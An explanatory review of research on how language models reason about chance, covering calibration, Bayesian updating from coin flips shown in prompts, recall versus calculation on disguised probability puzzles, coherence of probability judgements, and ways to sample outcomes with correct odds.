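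Confidence that hardly changes with difficulty would also produce the pattern in LifeEval, where confidence is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Some small models come close to stating a fixed confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Aggarwal's trained model shows that confidence values in training examples can shape the confidence a model later states, but not that this happened to commercial models.

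Reasoning models had the best-calibrated confidence in LifeEval despite a great deal of training on problems with one right answer, which counts against a simple version of this account. Writing out their reasoning may help them consider how likely a guess is to be right, or their training may differ in other ways. Researchers could help settle the matter by training the same base model on both single-answer questions and chance events, then asking for its confidence in each.

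### Why factual questions are different

With factual questions, a model's confidence can be useful even when the numbers are wrong. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on multiple-choice questions from five collections. It measured confidence by the token probability of the chosen answer, not by a number that the model stated. Most of the models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated.

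But right answers tended to have higher token probabilities than wrong ones. For GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 86% of the time. For Falcon 7B, the least accurate, the figure was 52%, barely better than chance. Poorly calibrated probabilities can still separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model gave 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one, it would be badly calibrated, but a user could reject every wrong answer by setting a threshold of 0.85. Plaut and colleagues found that when models could abstain, a threshold based on only 20 questions with known answers improved results.

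On the question sets that Michael and colleagues used, answers with higher stated confidence were more often right, although the models were overconfident on average, with 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. For the three models where the researchers could compare stated confidence with token probability, stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated. The comparison is imperfect because the models reasoned before answering, which inflates the token probability of the final answer.

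Stated confidence can't rank guesses about a fair die by how likely they are to be right, because every guess has the same one-in-six chance. If a model is 90% confident in some guesses and 60% in others, the difference is noise, and no confidence threshold can separate its right guesses from its wrong ones. Ranking is possible when the odds differ. Suppose half of the coins are fair and half land heads 90% of the time. A forecaster who knows which is which will give a right guess more confidence than a wrong one about 74% of the time, counting ties as half. No forecaster can do better on those coins, because the remaining errors come from the randomness of the flips.

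## Learning a coin's bias from observed flips

Someone who doesn't know a coin's bias can learn it by watching flips. A language model can get the same evidence from flips listed in its prompt. Researchers call learning from the prompt in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever the model learns lasts only for that conversation.

### The Beta rule

Bayes' rule determines how much a forecaster should learn from each flip. The forecaster starts with a prior, which gives a weight to every possible probability of heads, θ. They multiply each weight by the probability of the observed flips if that θ were true, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.

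For coins, the usual prior is a Beta distribution, which is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. A particular sequence of n flips with h heads has a probability of θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the result is another Beta distribution, with a + h in place of a and b + n − h in place of b. Its average is the probability of heads on the next flip:

estimate = (a + h) / (a + b + n)

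The numbers a and b therefore work like heads and tails that the forecaster had already seen. Suppose a model starts with a prior that favors heads, with a = 8 and b = 2. Its estimate starts at 8/10, or 0.80. It falls to 18/30, or 0.60, after 10 heads in 20 flips, and to 58/110, or about 0.53, after 50 heads in 100 flips. If the model updates correctly, a bad prior matters less as the number of flips grows.

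A prior of 1 and 1 treats every bias as equally likely. Whatever the prior, the estimate depends only on the number of heads and tails, not their order, so a list of 64 flips gives the same information about the bias as a sentence stating the two totals.

### A hundred flips in a prompt

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) compared small open models with this rule. They tested models from the Gemma, Phi, Llama, Mistral and OLMoE families, most of them in both base and post-trained versions, and the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The prompts were 50 unfinished sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". The researchers took each model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails" as the next word, multiplying the token probabilities when a word had several tokens, and rescaled the two results to add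 up to 1.

With no flips in the prompt, every model favored heads. Telling a base model the coin's bias ("When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time") had almost no effect, and it still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Post-trained models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated figure was 0% or 100%. Showing a model example flips worked better than stating the bias. Three flips brought Llama 3.1 8B much closer to the coin's true odds, and more flips brought it closer still, but some error remained even after 100. Larger Pythia models learned no better than smaller ones.

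Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update much as Bayes' rule requires, and that most of the error comes from the prior. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) similarly blames wrong assumptions about the process more than faulty updating. But a further test by Gupta and colleagues makes the updating look less sound. They showed the models 100 flips from a coin that landed heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and 25% of the time after that. The plain Beta rule didn't fit the models' predictions. A version that shrinks the old counts before adding each new flip fitted much better:

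a ← γa + 1 after heads, b ← γb + 1 after tails

Each step multiplies both counts by γ, and the new flip adds 1 to one of them. If γ is 1, this is the ordinary rule. If γ is lower, the total a + b levels off at 1/(1 − γ) after many flips, which limits how much evidence the model can hold.

| Model | Best-fitting γ | Most evidence it can hold, in flips |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 0.91 | 11.2 |
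| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE, base | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, post-trained | 0.31 | 1.4 |

Gupta and colleagues call this a slight discount, which understates it even for the top rows. At a γ of 0.88, only about 8% of the prior is left after 20 flips, so the prior can't explain much of the error after that. The estimate for a fair coin would also keep varying by about 0.13 either side of one half, whereas counting 100 flips fully would reduce that to 0.05. At the bottom of the table, the latest flip outweighs the prior and all earlier flips combined.

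Some forgetting was reasonable in this test because the coin changed, but a γ of 0.3 would make sense only for a coin that changed almost constantly. The prior is a good explanation for a model's errors over the first few flips, but a poor one for errors that remain after 100 flips.

### One flip per message

Gupta and colleagues mostly had models continue a text, whereas *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave assistants the flips one at a time in a conversation. It tested seven post-trained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on coins that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Each user message reported one flip, followed by the stock reply "Noted." At each test point, the last message also gave the running totals and asked for a prediction of the next flip. The study compared these predictions with those of the Beta rule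 with a prior of 1 and 1.

The benchmark has three descriptions of the coin. One doesn't mention the odds, one says the bias is unknown and one says the coin is fair. If the bias is unknown, 75 heads in 100 flips should move the estimated chance of heads to 76/102, or 0.745. If the coin is described as fair, the estimate should stay at 0.5 unless the forecaster starts to doubt the description (a fair coin gives 75 or more heads about once in 3.5 million sets of 100 flips). The main results cover only the unknown bias, so they don't show whether models respond differently when told the coin is fair.

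The models answered A or B, and many models tend to pick one letter whatever it stands for. Samanta and colleagues therefore asked every question twice, once with A for heads and once with A for tails, and averaged the two probabilities of heads. Suppose a model estimates the probability of heads at 0.60 but adds 0.15 to whichever outcome is labelled A. It gives heads 0.75 when heads is A and 0.45 when heads is B, and the average is 0.60.

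Averaging over the two labellings removes the letter preference exactly only if the preference adds the same amount to the probability every time. If it acts on the logits instead, averaging moves extreme estimates towards 0.5. For example, a model with an estimate of 0.90 for heads and a logit preference of 2 for A would give heads 0.985 when it is labelled A and 0.549 when it is labelled B, which average 0.77.

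All the models' probabilities tended to move in the right direction, and larger models separated the three coins more clearly. But smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often gave probabilities near 0 or 1 for coins that were only moderately biased. Letter preferences could partly explain why the smaller models stayed near 50%. The larger models may have overshot because the prompt asked them to predict the flip. A large model may estimate the bias well and still put nearly all its probability on the likelier side, which is the best strategy for a prediction. This test can't distinguish that from overestimating the bias.

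The packaging of the flips also mattered, and neither explanation covers that. Samanta and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 3B the same kind of evidence in messages of different sizes:

| Flips per message | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error against the Beta rule | 0.264 | 0.182 | 0.158 | 0.153 | 0.177 | 0.215 | 0.182 |

With one flip per message, the model did worse than if it had always answered 50%, which would give an error of about 0.18. The gap between formats was smaller for larger models. Gupta and colleagues found agreement with Bayes' rule, but Samanta and colleagues conclude that this agreement depends heavily on circumstances.

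### The same estimate with different evidence behind it

An estimate alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A forecaster with prior counts of 1 head and 1 tail and another with prior counts of 50 heads and 50 tails both put the chance of heads at 0.50. After both see a single head, the first raises its estimate to 0.67 (2/3) and the second to 0.505 (51/101).

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, use this contrast to separate the content of a belief (the current estimate) from its weight (the number of new flips it is worth). They gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, evidence about a coin of unknown bias, either as a record of every flip or as a summary such as "16 heads and 48 tails". They then added 16 new flips, of which 25% or 75% were heads, and measured how far the estimate moved. The weight is

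w = m × (effect of the old proportion of heads) / (effect of the new proportion)

where m is the number of new flips. Under the Beta rule with a prior of 1 and 1, 64 old flips and 16 new ones have effects of 64/82 and 16/82, so w is 16 × 64/16 = 64. Any record or summary of 64 flips should therefore have a weight of 64. The table gives the measured weights for seven of the models when they answered without reasoning. The researchers asked for the estimate in two ways, as the probability that the next toss is heads and as the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses.

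| Model | Next toss, record | Next toss, summary | Next 100, record | Next 100, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 13 | 40 | 56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21 | 13 | 46 | 52 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 107 | 38 | 151 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53 | 42 | 24 | 128 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23 | 21 | 28 | 37 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 32 | 34 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 25 | 20 | 9 |

These differences are large enough to matter. Suppose a model's estimate is 50% and the 16 new flips include 12 heads. Ignoring any other prior, the estimate should rise to 55% if the old evidence is worth 64 flips, to 64% if it is worth 13, and to 53% if it is worth 107. Larger models were no closer to 64 flips on average than smaller ones. The three largest did treat a record and a summary about equally when asked about the next toss, but they gave both less than half the proper weight.

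The layout of the flips also affected how much weight the new ones received. Llama 3.1 8B's prediction of the next outcome didn't respond to the 16 new flips when they continued the line that held the first 64, but it responded nearly twice as strongly as it should under the Beta rule when they began a new line.

The study also helps explain why base models ignored the stated bias in the tests by Gupta and colleagues. On a scale where 1 means following the evidence fully, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.74 for a record of 64 flips and 0.01 for a stated rate when measured by its next-outcome probabilities. When measured by its answers about the next 100 tosses, it scored 0.02 for the record and 0.99 for the stated rate. Depending on the question, a tester could conclude that this model learns from flips and ignores stated rates, or the reverse.

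Li and colleagues propose that the models estimate the bias again from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count of the evidence, and that the weight depends on what they pick up in that rereading. In one test, they blocked Llama 3.1 8B's access to the first 48 of 64 flips when it answered, although it had processed the later flips with the earlier ones in view. The weight fell to 29% of its previous value, which suggests that the model hadn't stored a usable total as it processed the later flips.

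Another test changed the model's internal activity so that it made the prediction it would have made after a different record of flips. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, 16 new flips removed most of this artificial belief, while a neutral passage about a library left it in place. The account predicts that the belief should give way easily, because no flips in the text supported it. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the belief lasted at least as well as one based on real flips. That model's design differs in that most of its layers carry forward a summary of earlier text, so the account may not apply to every kind of model.

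Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion. Both a record and a summary of 64 flips then had a weight of 58 to 67. The answer depended on the written count even when that count was wrong. In 179 of the 183 Qwen3.8-27B traces where a miscount changed the result, the model gave the answer that followed from the miscount.

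Some newer commercial models also come close without long reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning switched off, gave both forms of evidence a weight of 58 to 64. Claude Opus 5.5 gave both 66, though its reasoning can't be switched off. GPT-6 Sol, also with reasoning off, gave a record 67 to 72 but a summary only 39 to 49. These companies don't publish how their models work, so outsiders can't tell what caused the improvement.

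### Inference or counting?

A model whose predictions follow the Bayesian curve may not be doing inference. With a prior of 1 and 1, the Beta rule just adds one head and one tail to the counts and takes the frequency of heads. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the observed frequency is 0.75 and the Bayesian estimate is 0.745. A program that counted the words "heads" and "tails" in the prompt would match the curve almost perfectly without any notion of a coin. Gupta and colleagues claim only that the models' predictions behave in a Bayesian way.

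Order is a better test, because the Beta rule ignores it. The models fail this test because they forget earlier flips, at least if they are supposed to be watching a coin that never changes. Another test has a model continue its own sequence and checks whether its estimate drifts predictably. A Bayesian estimate doesn't, a condition that mathematicians call the martingale property. For example, a forecaster with counts of 18 for heads and 12 for tails estimates the chance of heads at 0.60. A head would raise the estimate to 19/31 and a tail would lower it to 18/31, but since heads has a 60% chance, the average is still exactly 0.60. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that Falck, Wang and Holmes, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), found violations on several simple tasks and concluded that language models aren't Bayesian in general. Passing would have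 proved less, because a forecaster who forgets old flips at a steady rate also passes.

A model can also match the frequencies of a process it has misunderstood. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models long games of rock-paper-scissors. Some players chose at random with fixed odds, while others followed a rule, such as a set response to the opponent's last move. The models had to identify each player's strategy and continue the game. In 41.8% of the 282 cases where they got the strategy wrong, the frequencies of their moves were still within a total variation distance of 0.02 of the correct ones. The histories contained enough information, since a standard statistical method identified every strategy. When the history grew from 100 rounds to 1,000, all seven models got worse at recognising players whose moves didn't depend on earlier rounds,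 even though they had more evidence.

Simple word counting can't fully explain this either, because models also use summaries such as "48 tails", which don't list each flip. The evidence fits looser frequency tracking, in which a model estimates a proportion from whatever the text makes prominent, such as the latest flips, a new line or a written total. When a model reasons, it counts explicitly, which is the correct inference for a coin with a flat prior.

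Counting and Bayesian updating give different answers when some of the evidence isn't a count. Suppose a source that is right 95% of the time says a coin lands heads 25% of the time, and the next 16 flips include 8 heads. Counting puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 50%. A Bayesian who treats a wrong source as uninformative would lower the chance that the source is right from 95% to 86%, because 8 heads is somewhat surprising if the source is right, and would put the chance of heads on the next flip at 28%. Li and colleagues gave reasoning models problems of this kind. The share of traces that included reasoning about whether the source was right was 46% for Qwen3-32B, 18% for Qwen3.8-27B and 6% for Qwen3.5-122B. Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the source and used only the flips (54% of its traces).

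## Tests that separate reasoning about chance from recall

A model can seem to calculate a probability when it is only recalling one. Nearly every text about a fair coin puts the chance of heads at one half, so a model could repeat that figure without working it out. Counting the flips in a prompt can also look like Bayesian inference. Testers try to tell recall from calculation by editing a problem and checking whether the answer changes when it should.

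### What reasoning and recall each predict

Some tests change only the surface of a problem, such as the names, the story or the order of the options. A model that works out the odds should still give the same answer, while one that matches familiar wording should start to fail. Other tests keep most of the wording but change the mathematics, so a model that relies on recall should repeat the old answer when reasoning would give a new one. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies both predictions to mathematics problems.

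A model that reasons will still make mistakes, so one failure proves little. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, assume that such mistakes are random slips, which should be equally common in the original and edited versions. Their test ignores problems that a model gets right in both versions or wrong in both, and compares the other two counts:

z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

Here a is the number of problems the model solves only in the original version, and b is the number it solves only in the edited version. If a is 25 and b is 5, z is 3.65. Random slips would produce a gap that large about once in 3,000 tests.

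Jiang and colleagues base one of their examples on the Linda problem, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Linda is a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and people are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. GPT-4 avoided it on a new problem when the prompt included the Linda problem as a worked example, but committed it when Linda was renamed "Bob" in that example.

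### Problems about chance in disguise

In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) found a similar weakness in models newer than GPT-4. They tested models from eight companies, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 50 standard exercises from an Italian university textbook and 20 counterintuitive problems. Each of the 16 versions tried every problem four times. Average accuracy was 0.96 on the standard exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive ones.

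Nine model versions scored above 0.99 on the standard exercises. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning scored highest on the counterintuitive ones, at 0.84. Reasoning helped every model except Mistral Large 3 much more on the counterintuitive problems than on the standard ones. With only 20 problems, small differences between models mean little. A model that really solves 59% of such problems could easily score 0.48 or 0.70 on another set of 20.

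The gap between 0.96 and 0.59 isn't enough to show recall, because some of the counterintuitive problems are harder to solve. One involves two players who check 100 hidden coins in different orders, and solving it requires adding up the chances over all possible finishing times. A better test compares a familiar problem with a disguised one that uses the same mathematics.

Consider a classic puzzle about a taxi. In a city where 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue, a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that a taxi was blue. Many people put the chance that it was blue at 80%, but blue taxis are rare, so many reports of a blue taxi are mistakes:

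0.15 × 0.80 / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29 = 41%

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability*, the companion paper with all 20 problems, move the same structure to a fruit market. A basket holds 54 red apples and 6 green ones. A blindfolded man who can tell the colours apart by touch 85% of the time picks an apple and says it is green. The chance that he is right is

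0.10 × 0.85 / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 0.085 / 0.22 = 17/44, or 39%

A model that applied Bayes' rule would solve both problems, but one that had memorised "41%" or repeated the 85% in the text would get the apple problem wrong.

Almost all the models were close to perfect on the classic problems, except on Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group can reverse when the groups are combined. On the disguised versions, accuracy fell by more than 20% on average. The worst results came from models without reasoning, including GLM 5, Qwen 3.5 Flash, Grok 4 and two Mistral models.

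This suggests that models recall some answers, but also that they don't rely on recall alone. Most of the problems require a specific number, so a model that couldn't calculate would seldom get a disguised one right. A model that solves every classic problem and 75% of the disguised ones could be reasoning correctly three-quarters of the time and relying on memory for the rest.

Even that split is uncertain. Some of the stronger models recognised the original problem despite the new story, so the drop may understate their reliance on memory. The drop may also overstate it, because a new story can make a problem harder. There were at most 20 pairs of problems, too few for firm conclusions about any one model. A model might solve five problems only in the familiar version and none only in the disguised one, but a result that lopsided, in either direction, would occur one time in 16 even if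 the disguise made no difference.

### Wrong answers and other readings

A few of the reference answers are also open to dispute. In one problem, a man steals two plants at random from 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and Bob sees "that one of the two plants was a petunia". The reference answer gives the probability that both were petunias as 1/2, which is right if Bob happened to see one of the plants. If he learned only that at least one was a petunia, the answer is 1/3. In the two-child problem, which asks about a family's second child given partial information about the children, the answer also depends on how the information was obtained (*Formulation of probability theory problem with subtle condition*, 2024).

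In another problem, a contestant finds 8 million in one envelope and can switch to a second, which holds either half or twice as much. The reference answer is an expected 8.06 million after switching, but the solution treats every amount as a whole number of millions. If the amounts can be any whole number of currency units, which is a natural reading, the expected value is about 7.93 million, so switching loses money on average. Even if every model scored zero on both problems because of the wording, removing them would raise the average only to about 0.66, far below 0.96.

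Avena and colleagues also added misleading hints to the prompts, phrased as a user's opinion about the answer. A wrong number alone lowered accuracy by 11%, and a wrong number with an argument based on a typical human error lowered it by 7%. The drop was 34% when the argument came from another model's failed attempt at the same problem. These are relative changes, so a drop from 0.60 to 0.40 would count as 33%. Gemini 3 Flash was affected least, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus lost a lot of accuracy despite scoring well without hints. Step-by-step reasoning did not clearly reduce the effect of the hints.

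The results with hints show a practical weakness but provide little evidence of recall, because a model may work through a plausible argument and miss the error in it, as a student might. The failed attempts at each problem came from the best model that had got it wrong, so their errors were probably harder to spot than those in the arguments the researchers wrote.

### When the familiar answer is wrong

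Changing a problem's mathematics reveals more, because a model that relies on recall should then make one particular mistake. In the classic Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't have the car behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins the car two-thirds of the time.

In the version by Avena and colleagues, the contestant wants one particular "golden" sheep instead of the car. The host can't tell the two sheep apart, and opens a door with the ordinary one. There are three cases, each with a starting probability of 1/3:

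| Behind the contestant's door | Chance that the host shows the ordinary sheep | Share after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Staying therefore wins two-thirds of the time, the reverse of the classic answer. Several models still recommended switching, which looks much more like a remembered answer than an arithmetic mistake.

The same method works outside probability. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles by changing a few words in each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which can be explained by counting the days. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while 100 people scored 50.5%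 on the originals and 80.5% on the altered ones.

Fascendini and colleagues also measured memory directly by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. When models had memorised a riddle better, they were more likely to solve it but less likely to solve its altered version. That pattern is difficult to explain without recall. But the models answered without extended reasoning, so the result doesn't show how they would do if they could work through the problem first.

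Jev, a newer kind of model built by the company TypeSafe for quick decisions, returns probabilities for listed answers instead of writing text. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave it a classic conjunction problem and an adapted version with the same logic. It answered the classic correctly in all 500 responses and the adaptation incorrectly in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95% in the wrong answers. Across 30 more conjunction tasks, it broke the conjunction rule in 54% of responses. But it solved adapted versions of three short word puzzles in every response, so new wording doesn't always make it fail.

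### Checking whether the odds fit together

Recall is less useful when a question has no well-known answer, but a tester then has no answer key either. Coherence tests avoid this by asking several related questions and checking that the answers fit together. For any two events A and B,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

If A is rain and B is cold, adding their probabilities counts cold, rainy days twice. Subtracting the probability that a day is both cold and rainy gives the probability of rain or cold. Subtracting the probability of rain or cold as well leaves zero.

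In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 against this identity and seven others. They chose 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England in 2025 and half about politics and society. For each pair of events, A and B, they asked the models separately for the probability of A, B, both, either, A without B, and B without A.

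The errors followed a pattern known from experiments on people. Identities with as many probabilities added as subtracted came out close to zero. With one more added than subtracted, the total was too high, and with two more, the error was about twice as large. Larger models had smaller errors, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths explain this with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgement. A person imagines N cases, counts how many fit the event, and applies the Beta rule for coin flips with a prior centred on one half. If θ is the person's underlying probability and β is the strength of the prior, the average answer is

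answer = (N × θ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, every answer becomes 0.8θ + 0.1, which pulls it towards one half:

| Event | Coherent probability | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cold | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Rain and cold | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Cold without rain | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Rain or cold | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The identity above still gives zero (0.50 + 0.42 − 0.26 − 0.66) because the distortions cancel. But the probability of rain plus the probability of cold without rain should equal the probability of rain or cold, and here the sum is 0.10 too high. A model's answers can therefore satisfy the best-known identity and still violate another.

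The theory also predicts that repeated answers vary most when their average is near 50%, as the models' answers did. To connect the theory with language models, Zhu and Griffiths show that, under certain assumptions, predicting the next word amounts to Bayesian inference about the event. They accept that one of these assumptions may not strictly hold for tokens, and that their results can't rule out a rival theory in which random noise distorts each judgement. Any tendency for answers to shift towards 50% would also produce the pattern in the identities, so the results don't show that a model draws imaginary samples.

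### Later coherence tests

More recent studies extend this work by using other events and identities. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave GPT-5 and a large group of people the same task. GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 100%. It sometimes rated a combination of events as more likely than one of those events alone, but it made fewer kinds of error than people did.

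The direction of a model's error can also depend on how the tester obtains the probabilities. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The probabilities of "yes" to the two questions should add up to 1. The token probabilities added up to 0.74 on average, while the probabilities the model stated added up to 1.05.

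Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven newer models on invented situations, which they couldn't have memorised. In one, several sources report on whether a fictional textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from their records how reliable they are. If the chance that a newspaper is careful is 0.258, and the chance of closure is 0.114 with a careful paper and 0.374 with a careless one, the overall chance should be

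0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each figure in a separate conversation and measured the gap, in log-odds, between the model's direct answer and the one implied by its other answers. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points, and a gap of 0.8 is about 19 points.

| Model | All problems | Source reliability, every rate given | Linked claims, described in words |
|---|---|---|---|
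| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.000 | 0.164 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.045 | 0.230 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.307 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.055 | 0.368 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.013 | 0.641 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.043 | 0.438 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.020 | 0.798 |

On the simpler problems, such as the one about the textile plant, all seven models were nearly coherent when the text gave every rate, and their answers were almost exactly right. Recall does not easily explain this, since the situations were new. Most models had wider gaps when a statement was true only if several linked claims were all true. Even with every rate given, these gaps ranged from 0.012 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.376 for Claude Haiku 5.5. They grew further when models also had to turn phrases such as "usually" into numbers.

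Some of the inconsistency was noise. Potash asked some questions in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap remained across all of them. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but the part that remained across wordings was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, and GLM's was too small to distinguish from zero. Longer reasoning on the same question made no detectable difference.

A model can give inconsistent answers without contradicting itself in its reasoning. As *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) points out, the rules of probability don't require answers from separate calls to agree. A model may take "usually" to mean 70% in one call and 80% in another, and calculate correctly both times.

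### What the failures imply

Biased coin flips from a model are poor evidence that it can't reason about chance. When Jang and colleagues swapped the odds, GPT-4o used them correctly but still sampled poorly. Similarly, a person who understands probability perfectly may be unable to invent a random sequence.

Giving the correct odds is equally weak evidence that a model can reason. The textbook exercises Avena and colleagues used could have been in the training data, along with many similar ones, so a score of 0.96 doesn't show how the models reached their answers.

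Avena and colleagues' conclusion that models are "not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners" is broader than their evidence supports. They cite a score of 95% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad and contributions to research mathematics. Models that can prove difficult new theorems can clearly reason in general, and the fruit market problem needs only one application of Bayes' rule.

The results better fit a narrower explanation, that familiar wording can trigger a remembered answer before the model has checked whether it applies, especially when the model answers without reasoning. The results on the golden sheep and the altered riddles fit this explanation, as does the good performance on Potash's simpler problems when the text gave every rate. It doesn't explain the gaps on the linked claims, where the models had no familiar answer to recall. Success on long proofs doesn't rule it out,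 because researchers usually give a model more time for a proof and check the result. Researchers could test the explanation by telling models to list the cases before they answer. If the models can reason about chance but recall interferes, most of the errors on the golden sheep should disappear.

### Controls for a convincing test

None of these studies has every control it would need to separate reasoning from recall. A convincing test would combine several of them:

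- Each familiar problem needs a disguised version with the same mathematics and similar difficulty, and another version that looks familiar but has a different answer. There should be at least a hundred such sets, compared one by one as Jiang and colleagues do.
- A program should generate new numbers and names, and testers should check whether the models can recognise or complete the original text.
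- The wording should allow only one answer. Independent solvers should check the reference answers, and graders should accept any other valid reading.
- Testers should ask for the odds rather than a random draw, and leave out hints. Open questions are better than multiple choice because a lucky guess is less likely. If there are options, testers should vary their names and order, since models often prefer one name or position.
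- Each question needs several wordings and repeated calls, to separate noise from lasting errors. The same models should answer with and without reasoning.
- Coherence tests should include identities that don't cancel a pull towards 50%, and should also score accuracy. As Li, He and Li note, a model that gave each of three labels a probability of 1/3, whatever the text, would be perfectly coherent and useless.

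## Ways to make a model's chances come out right

A model that works out the odds correctly still needs a source of randomness to produce outcomes with those odds. The available fixes differ mainly in whether that randomness comes from a program outside the model, the model's own text, or token probabilities corrected by further training.

### A random number from outside

The simplest fix is to have a program make the random choice instead of the model. For a 70:30 choice between A and B, the program can generate a random number between 0 and 1 and return A if it is below 0.7 and B otherwise. This takes little compute and gives the exact odds, but it is less reliable when the model has to run the generator itself.

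Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code for each draw. The code called a standard random-number function but usually didn't set a seed, the starting value from which the generator calculates its numbers. Each request ran in a fresh environment, and the results became deterministic, possibly because the environment always started from the same seed. Telling the models to seed the generator, for instance with the current time, solved the problem for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out the seeding step. Requests made at almost the same moment could still produce certain numbers too often.

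Another option is to put a random number in the prompt and have the model convert it into an outcome with the right odds. Qwen3 models did this accurately if they were large enough. For example, given the number 0.0250 and a bell curve with a mean of −23 and a standard deviation of 1, Qwen3-32B looked for the point with 2.5% of the curve below it, which is 1.96 standard deviations under the mean, and answered −24.96. Conversion also worked for choosing among four directions with unequal odds and, with Gemini 3.0 Pro, for drawing from a mixture of two bell curves.

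Gu and colleagues then gave models the code of a random number generator and a seed, and had them work through the calculation in text. For the digits 0 to 9, Qwen3-8B matched the program's output 97.5% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 21.3%. The generator for a bell curve was harder because it needs two random numbers, and the models made mistakes multiplying the very large numbers required for the second.

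Every call also needs a different seed. When the models had to choose the seeds themselves, they picked some more often than others, and the bias came back. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a sampling tool that keeps its state between calls, so it never restarts from the same place.

### An outside coin and a biased judge

*Flipping Against All Odds* leaves part of the draw to the model. It adapts rejection sampling, an old statistical method that turns draws from one distribution into draws from another by throwing some of them away. A program flips a fair coin, and the model decides whether to keep the result. The chance of keeping outcome x should be

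A(x) = P(x) / (M × Q(x))

P is the target distribution, Q is the distribution of the proposed flips, and M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x), which ensures that no chance exceeds 1. Suppose the target is a coin that gives 1 with a probability of 70% and 0 with a probability of 30%:

M = max(0.7/0.5, 0.3/0.5) = 1.4

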